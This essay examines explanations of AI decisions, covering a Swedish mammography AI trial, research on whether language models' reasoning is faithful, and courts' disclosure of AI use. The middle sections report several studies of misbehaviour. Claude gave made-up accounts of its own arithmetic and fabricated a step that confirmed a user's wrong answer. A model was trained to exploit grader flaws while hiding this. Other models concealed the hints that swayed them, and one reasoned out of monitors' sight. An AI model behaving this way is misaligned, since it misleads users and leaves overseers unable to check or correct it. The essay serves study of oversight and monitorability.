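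The trial offers some reassurance. In the interim analysis, Transpara flagged 490 women as extra high risk, and radiologists called back only 189 of them, 136 of whom had cancer. Calling back the other 301 as well would have raised false alarms in the AI group by almost half, from 617 to 918, if none of those women had cancer. The good results came from radiologists and software together, and the radiologists contributed partly by disagreeing with the software. This counts against the advice in *Supervising Automated Decisions* that people should not override a tool that performs better than they do.

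The opposite mistake, trusting a low score too much, is harder to detect. Radiologists knew the score when they read an image. Lång and colleagues intended it to influence them, so that they would call back fewer healthy women with low scores and look more carefully at images with high scores. There is no sign in the interval cancers that this did harm overall, but the researchers warn that radiologists may come to rely on the AI too much once they believe it is safe.

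The trial cannot show whether the marks helped, because radiologists in the AI group had both the marks and the scores, while those in the other group had neither. Two recent papers do not settle the question either, because neither reports an experiment on how often explanations help doctors catch mistakes. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. In a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, Blackman found a convincing case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

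Such an experiment would give all the doctors the same cases and the same AI answers, some of them wrong, but show an explanation to only half the doctors. It would count how often each group accepted wrong answers and how often it rejected right ones. Both counts are needed because an explanation that made doctors suspicious of every answer would also lead them to accept fewer wrong ones. Until there is convincing evidence of this kind, hospitals should not treat an added explanation as a safety measure.

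### What a trial has to disclose

If testing is to replace explanation, outsiders need to know exactly what the researchers tested. The Swedish results apply to version 1.7.0 of Transpara with particular cut-offs and one type of X-ray machine. An update could change its behaviour, so the researchers are storing the images to test later versions. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* shows that a change of conditions can matter even without an update. Google's mammography AI did well on 115,973 stored mammograms from British screening services, but when researchers ran it at 12 sites, the new images differed enough that its cut-off needed adjusting. Clinics therefore have to publish their settings and keep checking the results.

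A trial report also has to describe who used the system and what they were allowed to do. Fourteen of the 16 Swedish radiologists had more than five years of experience. A clinic with less experienced staff, or one that let the AI clear low-risk images without a radiologist, could not rely on these results. The report should also include technical failures. Transpara gave no score for 368 women, and the researchers rightly counted them in the AI group, because a clinic would face the same failures.

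An average can hide serious errors for one group. *Supervising Automated Decisions* gives the example of a score that helps decide who receives a liver transplant. Women were 19% more likely to die on the waiting list than men with the same score. In the Swedish trial, the improvement in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. Up to 35% of the women invited were of immigrant background, but the researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so the trial cannot show whether the AI works equally well for them.

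Researchers should choose the main outcome in advance, publish the result even if it is disappointing, and say who paid for the study. A cancer charity and public bodies funded the Swedish trial, which makes it more independent than most validation studies of TrueAllele.

This requires much more openness about the system's use and results than most of the organisations in the earlier cases offered, but it does not require ScreenPoint to publish its code.

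### Decisions that people are entitled to contest

A woman whom the AI wrongly flags may have an anxious wait, but further tests will usually show that she is healthy. When a bank wrongly refuses someone a loan, it never finds out that they would have repaid it, so the applicant has to contest the refusal to get it corrected. But they cannot tell from an accuracy rate whether they were wrongly refused.

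People may also object to the reasons for a correct prediction. *Supervising Automated Decisions* discusses a questionnaire that estimates a patient's risk of misusing opioid painkillers. It gives women, but not men, a higher score if they were sexually abused as children. Its author meant it to identify patients who needed closer observation, but some doctors have used it to refuse treatment. Even if a trial proved the score accurate, a woman in severe pain could fairly object to losing her medicine because of what someone else did to her. The chapter therefore argues that when a tool predicts what people will do, they must also know which facts it used, so that they can check that they are being judged only by their own past choices.

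The distinction does not cover every case. CK's credit score and Loomis's risk score predicted behaviour, but BOSCO checked whether people met legal conditions, and its applicants needed reasons just as much. A better test is whether someone has a right to a particular result under rules the decision-maker must follow. Even a very accurate program can misapply those rules to one person.

Patients have rights too, and a woman whose cancer was missed at screening may want to know who was at fault. She can ask another radiologist to check whether the cancer was visible on the same mammogram, and nobody needs to explain Transpara's score for that. Loomis had no similar check, because no expert could examine him and determine whether he would commit another crime.

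## Language models' accounts of their own reasoning

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain its answers in fluent sentences and write out its reasoning before it answers. A radiologist cannot get such an explanation from Transpara for why it marked a spot. But the language model's account is output from the same black box as its answer, even if it makes the model seem more transparent than COMPAS or Transpara. A user who has only the text cannot tell whether the account is faithful, meaning whether it describes what actually produced the answer.

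Users may see two kinds of account of a model's reasoning. The first is an explanation they request after the model has answered. The model writes it like any other text, by repeatedly predicting a likely next word, and it comes too late to have influenced the answer. The second is reasoning text, also called a chain of thought, which many current models write before they answer. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to a scratchpad. A model can do only limited computation in one step, so on a hard problem it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back as input for the next step.

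Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is more likely to be faithful than an explanation it writes afterwards, because the answer can depend on it. But the model may still use something it never writes down, or write steps that don't affect the answer. Researchers check for this by tracing what happens inside the model, or by changing the question and seeing whether the written reasoning mentions the change.

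### How Claude added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, where they work. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had reached that answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

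The researchers found a different procedure inside the model, with two paths running at the same time. One path estimated the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get about 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

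Claude learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, which describe carrying the 1. It learned to add through training that adjusted its weights until its sums were correct, and nothing in that process required its method to match the explanation.

Claude's account is still a valid proof that the answer is 95, and a user who only wants to check the sum can follow it. But it would mislead someone who wanted to know what mistakes to expect from the model. Suppose the rough path had produced 89 instead of 92. The closest number ending in 5 would then be 85, so the model would be wrong by ten even though it had made no mistake in carrying.

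Explanations given afterwards can also be right. In another test, the researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. Claude suggested disturbed vision, then explained that the case looked like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The question had not mentioned preeclampsia, but the parts of the model that respond to it had been active before Claude answered. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude suggested asking about loss of appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem. Claude's explanation had therefore named something that shaped its answer. A reader could not tell from the wording alone that this explanation was faithful and the one in the other test was not.

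### How the tracing works

A neural network's individual units, called neurons, are hard to interpret because each one tends to respond to many unrelated things. The researchers get around this in four steps:

1. They build a replacement model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how they swap some of the original network's components for a more readable part that they have trained to imitate them.
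2. They label the features. These are the units of the new part, 30 million of them in the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and only a few are active at any time. To find out what a feature represents, the researchers look at the texts in which it is most active. One feature responds when a number ending in 6 meets a number ending in 9.
3. They draw an attribution graph for a single question. It shows which features were active and how strongly each one contributed to others and to the answer. They remove the weak connections and group features with similar meanings.
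4. They intervene in the original model. If the graph suggests that a group of features led to the answer, suppressing or replacing that group should change the answer in a predictable way.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, not Claude itself. The stand-in models that explain credit scores have the same weakness. In a simple example of an intervention, the researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude answered Austin, and the graph showed features for Texas between Dallas and Austin. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento.

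They also found that the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in texts that contain no written sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959. Claude predicted 1995 as the publication year, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction became 1998. Since 9 + 9 ends in 8, this is the change they would expect if the feature supplies the last digit.

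### How much the tracing leaves unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the questions they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. Even in these cases, they believe they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Wherever the replacement model's activity differs from the original's, they have to add a correction that nobody can interpret. They also copy, without explaining, the original model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words it draws information from. A graph may therefore show that Claude used a particular phrase but not why it picked out that phrase.

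The work is also slow. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, understanding the graph for a question of a few dozen words takes a few hours. Current models may write thousands of words of reasoning about one problem. A bank or a hospital could not check its chatbot's explanations this way, except perhaps in a few cases after a serious mistake.

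Tracing can sometimes reveal what a model's own account leaves out. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to exploit known flaws in a program that graded its answers, and penalised it for mentioning them. For example, the program gave higher grades to poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. A feature connected with these flaws was active in all 100 short test conversations, but in only one of 100 when the same text was not laid out as a conversation. When the researchers suppressed such features, the chance that Claude would add the extra verse fell from 48% to 12%. But the researchers had set up the hidden goal and knew what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues warn that an audit with these tools would quite probably miss an important problem, so finding nothing is weak evidence that a model is safe.

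### Reasoning backwards from a suggested answer

The same tools show that reasoning text can be unfaithful even though it comes before the answer. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote out the steps, and the matching features were active inside the model. When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude could not easily work out, it wrote that it had done the calculation. The researchers found no trace of one, but could not rule out that their method had missed it.

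In a third version, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude had to find the cosine and multiply it by 5. The graph showed it dividing the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it presented as the cosine. The real value is about 0.76 (in radians), so the invented step was also wrong. On this problem, Claude produced reasoning that led to whatever answer the researchers suggested, but on the problem with the square root, it reached the correct result regardless of the suggestion.

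This is worse than the made-up account of carrying the 1, because the sum was at least correct. Here the user had asked for a check on their work and received what looked like independent confirmation. They would have been better off if Claude had just said that it could not calculate the cosine.

### Experiments with planted hints

A cheaper test needs no access to the inside of a model. Researchers take multiple-choice questions and put each one to the model twice, once as it stands and once with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C only when the hint is there, the hint probably caused the switch. They then read the reasoning text to see whether it mentions the hint. The result is a simple fraction:

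rate of disclosure = answers that mention the hint / answers that the hint changed

In an invented example, researchers add a hint to 1,000 questions. The hint changes 200 answers, and the reasoning text mentions it in 50 of those cases, giving a disclosure rate of 25%. The other 800 questions are excluded because there was no influence to disclose. Models also change some answers at random between attempts, so careful researchers estimate how many and correct for them.

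The best-known experiment of this kind is reported in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it disclosed this 25% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, did so 39% of the time. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports a higher rate for the same model, 59%, and only 7% for a DeepSeek model not trained to reason. In that study, reasoning models did better than non-reasoning models with every type of hint. The study's hypothesis is that using fixed rules to reward models for correct answers encourages them to reason faithfully.

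A third experiment with DeepSeek-R1, in *Lie to Me* (2026), found a disclosure rate of 74.8%. The paper suggests three reasons why this differs from Chen and colleagues' result: its hints were more explicit, the version of the model available online may have changed, and the AI model that judged the texts accepted a wider range of statements as disclosure. Disclosure rates depend on the test as well as the model, so customers learn little when a company quotes a rate without describing the test.

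The rate matters most when the text mentions no hint. In the invented example, 950 reasoning texts are silent, and the hint changed the answer in 150 of these cases, or 16%. Before reading anything, one would have put the chance at 20%. A clean-looking text has barely reduced the suspicion. With a rate of 75%, as in *Lie to Me*, 50 of 850 silent texts would conceal an influence, or about 6%, which is a real improvement but still too high for a decision about someone's benefits. (Both figures assume that the text never mentions a hint that had no effect.)

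Because the hints were planted, these figures do not show how often models give false reasons for ordinary answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used no hints. It asked models whether one thing was bigger than another, and separately whether the second was bigger than the first. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time, so at least one argument was a rationalisation. This happened with 13% of the question pairs for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. The same Claude model had failed to mention three quarters of the hints that influenced it. These results are compatible because the 0.04% is a share of all question pairs, while the three quarters is a share of answers already known to be biased. A model's account of its reasoning can therefore be accurate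 nearly all the time and still be unreliable in the biased cases that an investigator cares about.

Users often see only a model's final answer, not its reasoning text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines cases in freely downloadable models where the reasoning text acknowledges an influence that the answer leaves out. A deployer who keeps the reasoning text may therefore have better information about a decision than the person it affects.

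### Why people still read the reasoning

AI developers use a model's reasoning text mainly to catch misbehaviour, usually by having another AI model read it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and answers, and that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. Monitorability means how well an observer can detect something about a model's behaviour, such as whether it is about to cause harm.

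The hint experiments may make reasoning text look less useful for this purpose than it is. A model can follow the hint "the answer is C" without working anything out, so it need not write the hint down. Breaking into a computer system or falsifying accounts takes many steps, and if a model cannot work them all out at once, it has to write at least part of the plan on the scratchpad. Researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argued in 2025 that reasoning text may be highly informative even when it is unfaithful by the usual tests.

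Reasoning text can also help users find ordinary mistakes. Lindsey and colleagues mention a study of medical questions in which wrong diagnoses were more likely to come with visible errors in the reasoning, which a doctor might spot. A doctor given only the diagnosis would have to rework the whole case to find the same error.

A convincing explanation can discourage people from checking the answer. If a chatbot calculates a tax bill without showing its working, a careful user will probably compare the figure with another source, but if it shows six tidy steps, the user may only check that the steps follow from each other. Anthropic concedes that Claude's invented reasoning can be very convincing. Automated monitors face a similar problem. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning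 is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Lindsey and colleagues think that in medicine it may not be acceptable to rely on written reasoning at all.

It is plausible that people make worse decisions with an unfaithful account of a model's reasoning than with no account, but none of these experiments measured this. The effect probably depends on how people use the account. They have good reason to reject an answer if the account contains a visible error, and to stop the model if it states an intention to cheat, but finding neither is a poor reason to trust the model.

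### Less of the reasoning is in the text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from competing AI companies and several other organisations, described reasoning text as a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. Its fragility became apparent in September 2026, when OpenAI's new model Astra caused alarm because it appeared to do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, that Astra's reasoning text contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

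Astra is reportedly a looped model, meaning it passes information through the same layers several times before it produces the next word. Each pass adds computation that does not appear on the scratchpad. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such losses of visible reasoning.

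In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how each stage of a model's development affects the usefulness of its reasoning text for monitoring. They used two indirect measures: how well a model solves problems when it has to answer without any reasoning text, and how well it can control what its reasoning text contains. A model that is good at the first has less need to write its reasoning down, and one that is good at the second could more easily leave something out.

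The first measure improved with pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers assess this stage by perplexity, which shows how uncertain the model is. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words. Models with lower perplexity reasoned better without writing. Some design changes also improved the first measure. The second measure tended to rise with reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good answers, and with training on text written by other models.

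Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as they become more intelligent. Developers would have to give up some progress to avoid this, because lower perplexity is one of their main aims. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) likewise reports, from pre-release tests, that models' visible reasoning is becoming less informative.

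Draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence of the link and proposes that every leading developer publish how its models' perplexity relates to the length of task they can complete without reasoning text. OpenAI has already done so. The request seems modest, since the figures would reveal little about how a company builds its models and would help deployers judge how far to rely on the reasoning text.

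The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when reading its reasoning text makes its answer easier to predict. The method does not use a monitor, which is an advantage because a model rewarded for satisfying a monitor may learn to fool it. They tried the method on three models whose reasoning text earlier training had made less useful, and the text became easier to monitor in all three.

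However, a model's text can predict its answer without faithfully describing how the model reached it. Claude's invented cosine predicted its final answer perfectly because Claude had chosen the value to fit. The training might make models state their conclusions more clearly but not reveal where those conclusions came from. The hint experiments are worth repeating on models trained this way.

Looking inside models cannot yet replace reading their reasoning text. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI has no promising backup for reading that text and does not use other methods that examine a model's internals, although it is investing more in alternatives. Tracing has also become more necessary as the amount of hidden computation grows.

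### What deployers can fairly tell users

Suppose a city council uses a language model to answer questions about housing benefit, and the model adds an explanation to each answer. The council can truthfully tell residents that the model wrote the explanation, that it may help them check the answer, and that it may not describe how the model reached the answer. "Points to check" would be a more accurate heading than "How this answer was produced", which claims more than anyone at the council knows. If residents see only a summary of the reasoning text, the council should tell them that too.

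Some facts about the answer can be verified without relying on the model's own account, although they do not reveal the model's inner workings. The council's records can show which version of the model it used, what the resident typed, which regulations the software supplied, and whether an employee read the reply. If the explanation cites a regulation, the software can link to it so that residents can check whether the explanation describes it accurately.

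A deployer who wants to present the explanations as the real reasons should test them first. The council could take 500 old enquiries, change only the resident's name or nationality, and run them again. If the answers change and the explanations never mention nationality, the council has found a bias and shown that the explanations don't give the real reasons. A test that found no problem would cover only the characteristics the council had thought to change, much as the journalists' tests of Rotterdam's fraud model did.

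When people have a legal right to an explanation, a model's account of its own reasoning is not enough. CK was entitled to know which of her data the credit agency had used and how. A language model asked about her refusal could have produced a reasonable-sounding paragraph on her address or income whether or not either had affected the decision. The deployer has to write the explanation from the data and rules behind the decision, although a model could help put it into plain language. An employee who makes the decision after reading the model's answer should give their own reasons and keep the model's text on file as something they consulted.

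## Judges who use language models: what a court must disclose

Judges have to give reasons for their decisions, and some now use language models to help prepare them. In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew orders that contained false quotations and other errors. They confirmed three months later that their staff had used AI. The parties had found the errors, but nobody had told them how the orders were written.

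### Two orders withdrawn in July 2025

On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The defendants' lawyers wrote to him on 22 July with complaints about the opinion, which Grassley (2025), the senator who chairs the US Senate's Judiciary Committee, later listed in a letter to Neals. The opinion attributed quotations to earlier rulings that did not contain them, and reported that courts had let cases go ahead when they had dismissed them. It also quoted CorMedix as announcing that it had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing", which did not appear in the cited source. This was a serious mistake because securities cases often depend on what a company told investors. Neals withdrew the opinion on 23 July, noting only that the court had entered it in error.

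Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an order on 20 July that temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in education. The order misquoted the law and referred to people who did not appear in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Wingate replaced the order three days later, after the state's lawyers asked for a correction. In August he called the errors "clerical".

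Neither judge mentioned AI at this stage. Reuters, citing an unnamed source, reported that a temporary assistant in Neals's court had used it. Grassley sent both judges written questions on 6 October, and they replied two weeks later. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from documents in the case file. Both judges said an early draft had entered the public record before the usual review. Several sentences in the two letters are almost identical, so the judges or their advisers probably coordinated their answers.

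Neals's corrected opinion of 19 August mentions the withdrawn one in a footnote, although Grassley had complained that it did not. In the footnote, which Neals quotes in his letter, the court wrote that it had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" and had withdrawn it. The footnote does not disclose that AI had contributed to the draft or that the draft contained false quotations.

Both judges removed the faulty texts from public view because they feared that people might cite them. A copy marked "withdrawn" would have dealt with that risk and kept the record complete. The texts are still in the case files because someone attached them to later submissions.

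Neals had already banned his staff from using generative AI for research and drafting, but only verbally. He put the ban in writing and tightened the review of drafts. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to check every draft, and staff must print the cited cases from a legal database and attach them. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors criticised Neals's ban and saw more to gain from using the technology. Wingate's rule looks more reliable, because it can catch an invented case whether a person or an AI invented it, while a ban works only if interns obey it. But printed cases would not have exposed the false quotations from CorMedix, which someone has to check against the parties' own documents.

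### What can go wrong when a model drafts or summarises

How well a judgment's reasons still serve the losing party and an appeal court when a model has helped depends on the task.

A judge who decides a case and then asks a model to write out the reasons can compare the draft with their own thinking and correct it. If the model writes the draft before the judge decides, the judge may accept a plausible argument that they would not have reached alone. The finished text can look the same either way, much as a language model's account of its own reasoning can sound right whether or not it is faithful. Mistakes in a draft are at least visible in the text, though, and CorMedix's lawyers could find them by checking the cited sources.

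A faulty summary is harder to detect. Suppose a tenant gives four reasons why a landlord may not evict her, the last being that the notice went to the wrong address. A model summarises her submission and leaves out the fourth reason. The judge then writes the judgment without further AI help, carefully rejecting the other three. Every sentence of the judgment may be true, but the tenant cannot tell whether the judge thought her last point too weak to mention or never saw it.

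### Sorting appeals at Spain's Supreme Court

Courts seldom explain why they take cases in a certain order or handle some together, so sorting mistakes may never come up in a judgment. On 1 October 2026 the civil chamber of Spain's Supreme Court began using an AI tool to help sort cases. According to El Derecho's *Justicia crea una herramienta de IA para el TS que agilizará recursos*, the tool extracts the parties, subject, legislation cited and legal arguments from each appeal and the documents filed with it. Staff can then assign groups of cases to different teams and deal with similar ones together. The justice ministry developed the tool with the court's technical office and runs it on the state's own servers.

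The chamber received 7,279 new cases in the first half of 2026, of which 6,881 were appeals claiming that a lower court had misapplied the law. Many were similar, which is a good reason to use the tool. The ministry stresses that the tool does not decide cases or propose judgments.

Sorting can still affect the outcome. Suppose 200 borrowers challenge the same clause in their mortgages, and one of them also argues that the bank changed the contract after he signed it. If the tool misses this argument, it will group his appeal with the other 199, and a lawyer who expects a standard case may read it less carefully. If the tool made such a mistake in 1% of the appeals from those six months, it would affect about 69 people.

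El Derecho gives no error rate for the tool and mentions no plan to tell the parties how the tool has classified their appeals. The court could send each party the list of arguments that the tool extracted from their appeal and let them correct it. This should take little work, and the lawyer who wrote the appeal is among the people best placed to notice a missing argument. The ministry could also publish test results. The same court held in the BOSCO case that there is only a weak case for keeping a program secret when the state has written it for a public duty, and this reasoning seems to apply here too.

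### Three things a court can disclose

A court can disclose that it used AI, for which task, and how it checked the output. The parties learn little from knowing only that it used AI. Neals points out that ordinary research tools now contain AI that users cannot avoid, and the software that his and Wingate's staff use to check citations also contains AI. If judges had to disclose every use, nearly all judgments would soon include the same statement.

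Disclosing which task the model did tells the parties where to look for mistakes. If it did the legal research, they can check the citations, and if it summarised their submissions, they can look for missing arguments. Explaining how the judge checked the output helps the parties decide how much checking they need to do themselves.

Christopher McNall, a judge in the UK's First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax disputes, disclosed more about his use of AI than most judges. In *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), taxpayers sought more documents from the tax authority, which had already disclosed 417. McNall granted part of the request and added a postscript on his use of AI. According to McGurk's *Use of AI in the Tribunal*, he used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which is available to judges on a secure platform, to summarise the documents. He treated the summaries as a first draft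 and did not use AI for legal research. Whittaker's *AI use in the courts* adds that McNall considered the application well suited to AI because it was a separate procedural matter that he could decide on paper. McNall wrote that the weighing of the arguments had been "entirely mine", as quoted in Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling*.

The postscript fully covers the first two disclosures but not the third. McNall wrote that he had satisfied himself that the summaries were accurate. This could mean that he had read every document or that he had compared a few passages, and he could have said which in one more sentence.

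### Does the judge's signature make disclosure unnecessary?

Many judges would consider even McNall's postscript unnecessary. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which applies in England and Wales, makes judges personally responsible for everything produced in their name, but says they generally need not describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. On this view, a judge who adopts a text is responsible for its reasons, even if someone else or a language model wrote the first draft.

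There are good arguments against requiring judges to disclose their use of language models. Law clerks have long drafted opinions for judges, and nobody expects judges to say who wrote which paragraph. An appeal court examines whether the reasons are sound, which does not depend on whether a model suggested the wording. Disclosure might also encourage losing parties to attack the software instead of the reasoning, and could reveal deliberations that courts keep confidential for good reason.

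However, the argument assumes that the judge has checked the text before adopting it. Neals and Wingate issued orders in their own names that, by their own accounts, had not gone through the usual review. A signature shows who must answer for an error but does not help anyone find it. The comparison with clerks is also imperfect, because a clerk who leaves out an argument has usually read it and can explain the omission if the judge asks, whereas a model's explanation might have nothing to do with the real cause.

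The ownership view is convincing when a judge has read the submissions, reached a decision and then used a model to improve the wording, but much weaker when a summary has replaced some of the reading. People who go to court assume that the judge has considered what they filed, and they should know if this is only partly true. The English guidance rightly requires judges always to read the underlying documents, but the parties cannot tell whether a judge has done so unless the judge confirms it.

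Courts will still need to disclose their use of language models as the models improve. Better models should invent fewer quotations, but judges will then have more reason to rely on them, and it will matter more whether the judge or the model weighed the arguments.

### The rules in 2026

No jurisdiction in this comparison clearly requires judges to make all three disclosures to the parties.

| | Kind of rule | Must the court disclose its use of AI and the task? | Must it disclose how it checked the output? |
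|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Guidance from October 2025 | Not generally | No, but judges must check it |
| US federal courts | Interim guidance from July 2025 | No, but users should consider it | No, but users should check it |
| India | Draft from June 2026 | Yes, if AI materially helps | Not in the main text |
| European Union | Law, with most duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 | On request, in some cases | Not expressly |

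The English judiciary has become more open about its general approach to AI. In October 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which covers how judges use AI and what safeguards apply. According to *England*, a Scottish Legal News report on the statement, AI may support court work but not replace judicial decisions. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) quotes the incoming head of civil justice in its title. A general statement helps the public, but it does not tell someone who has lost a case whether AI played a part in it.

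Witnesses may soon face a stricter disclosure rule than judges. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, recommended in October 2026 that people declare any use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). The difference makes some sense, because a witness statement should record the witness's own memory, and a model that improves the wording may change the content. But a judgment should also contain the judge's own evaluation, so the difference does not justify letting judges disclose nothing.

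The Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025) circulated interim guidance to all federal courts on 31 July 2025, days after the two orders were withdrawn. The guidance warns against delegating decisions to AI and recommends that users independently verify everything the AI produces. On disclosure, it recommends only that users consider whether to tell anyone, and whom, which leaves the decision to people whom disclosure may embarrass.

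India's proposal is the most demanding. Chambers and Partners' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts* reports that a trial court there relied on precedents that AI had made up. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* would require courts to inform the parties when AI materially assists with case management, document analysis or administration in a way that may affect the proceedings. This would cover a sorting tool like Spain's. Each court would keep a register of its AI systems, and judges could not blame the software for an invented citation. The regulations would also ban risk scores like COMPAS.

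Under the draft, a court could require a party who used AI to name the system, describe how much it helped and explain how they checked the result, but the main text gives the parties no matching right to question the court. The draft also seems to contradict itself. One regulation permits AI for legal research and summaries, while another absolutely bans "undisclosed, opaque, or unexplainable" systems wherever they may materially affect someone's rights. Language models are opaque, and a bad summary can affect someone's rights. The rules were still a draft in late November 2026, according to Jagran (2026), a Hindi newspaper. It also reports that Kerala's High Court already requires courts across the state to use AI for recording witness testimony.

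The EU's AI Act classes systems as high-risk if they help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments, are outside this class. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes what developers of high-risk systems must provide, including instructions on what a system can and cannot do and a design that lets users interpret its output. These duties require developers to inform the court but not the parties.

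The parties would have to rely on Article 86, which could entitle them to an explanation of the system's role in a decision. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) examine why litigants should have the rights to an explanation in the AI Act and the GDPR, which they see as a possible answer to the opacity of AI in courtrooms. But the Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Spain's tool might be exempt, in which case the borrower with the unusual argument would have no right under Article 86 to learn how it had classified his appeal.

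### The Dublin study of explained rulings

Courts might be more willing to disclose their use of AI if they expected disclosure to increase people's trust in them. Researchers at University College Dublin's business school and Trinity College Dublin tested the effect of explanations on 859 UK adults. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, describes the study. It names neither the paper nor a journal, and readers have to email a public relations agency for a copy of the paper.

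Participants imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another of how it had reached its recommendation, and the third received none. All three groups then answered questions on scales from one to seven.

| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
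| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The effects are large, but the release's headline overstates them by saying that people trust such decisions if someone explains the AI. Even with an explanation, participants rated reliability barely above the scale's midpoint of four and emotional trust below it, and on average they still leaned towards an appeal. All three groups knew that the court had used AI, so the study cannot show whether a court gains or loses trust by disclosing that it did.

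Flórez Rojas argues in *Algocracy in the Judiciary* (2025) that the legitimacy of law depends both on whether decisions are correct and on whether people accept them. The Dublin study measured acceptance. Fewer appeals would be welcome if people had understood that the decision against them was right, but not if the explanation had persuaded them to accept a wrong one.

Two of the results suggest that explanations led people to accept decisions more than to understand them. A general description of how the AI works tells someone almost nothing about their own case, yet it reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the 0.93 for an explanation of the recommendation. If understanding the decision had been the main cause, the explanation of the recommendation should have had a much larger effect. Feeling treated with respect also accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between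 explanations and trust. Respect is a good reason to explain a decision, but people can feel respected by a court that has made a mistake.

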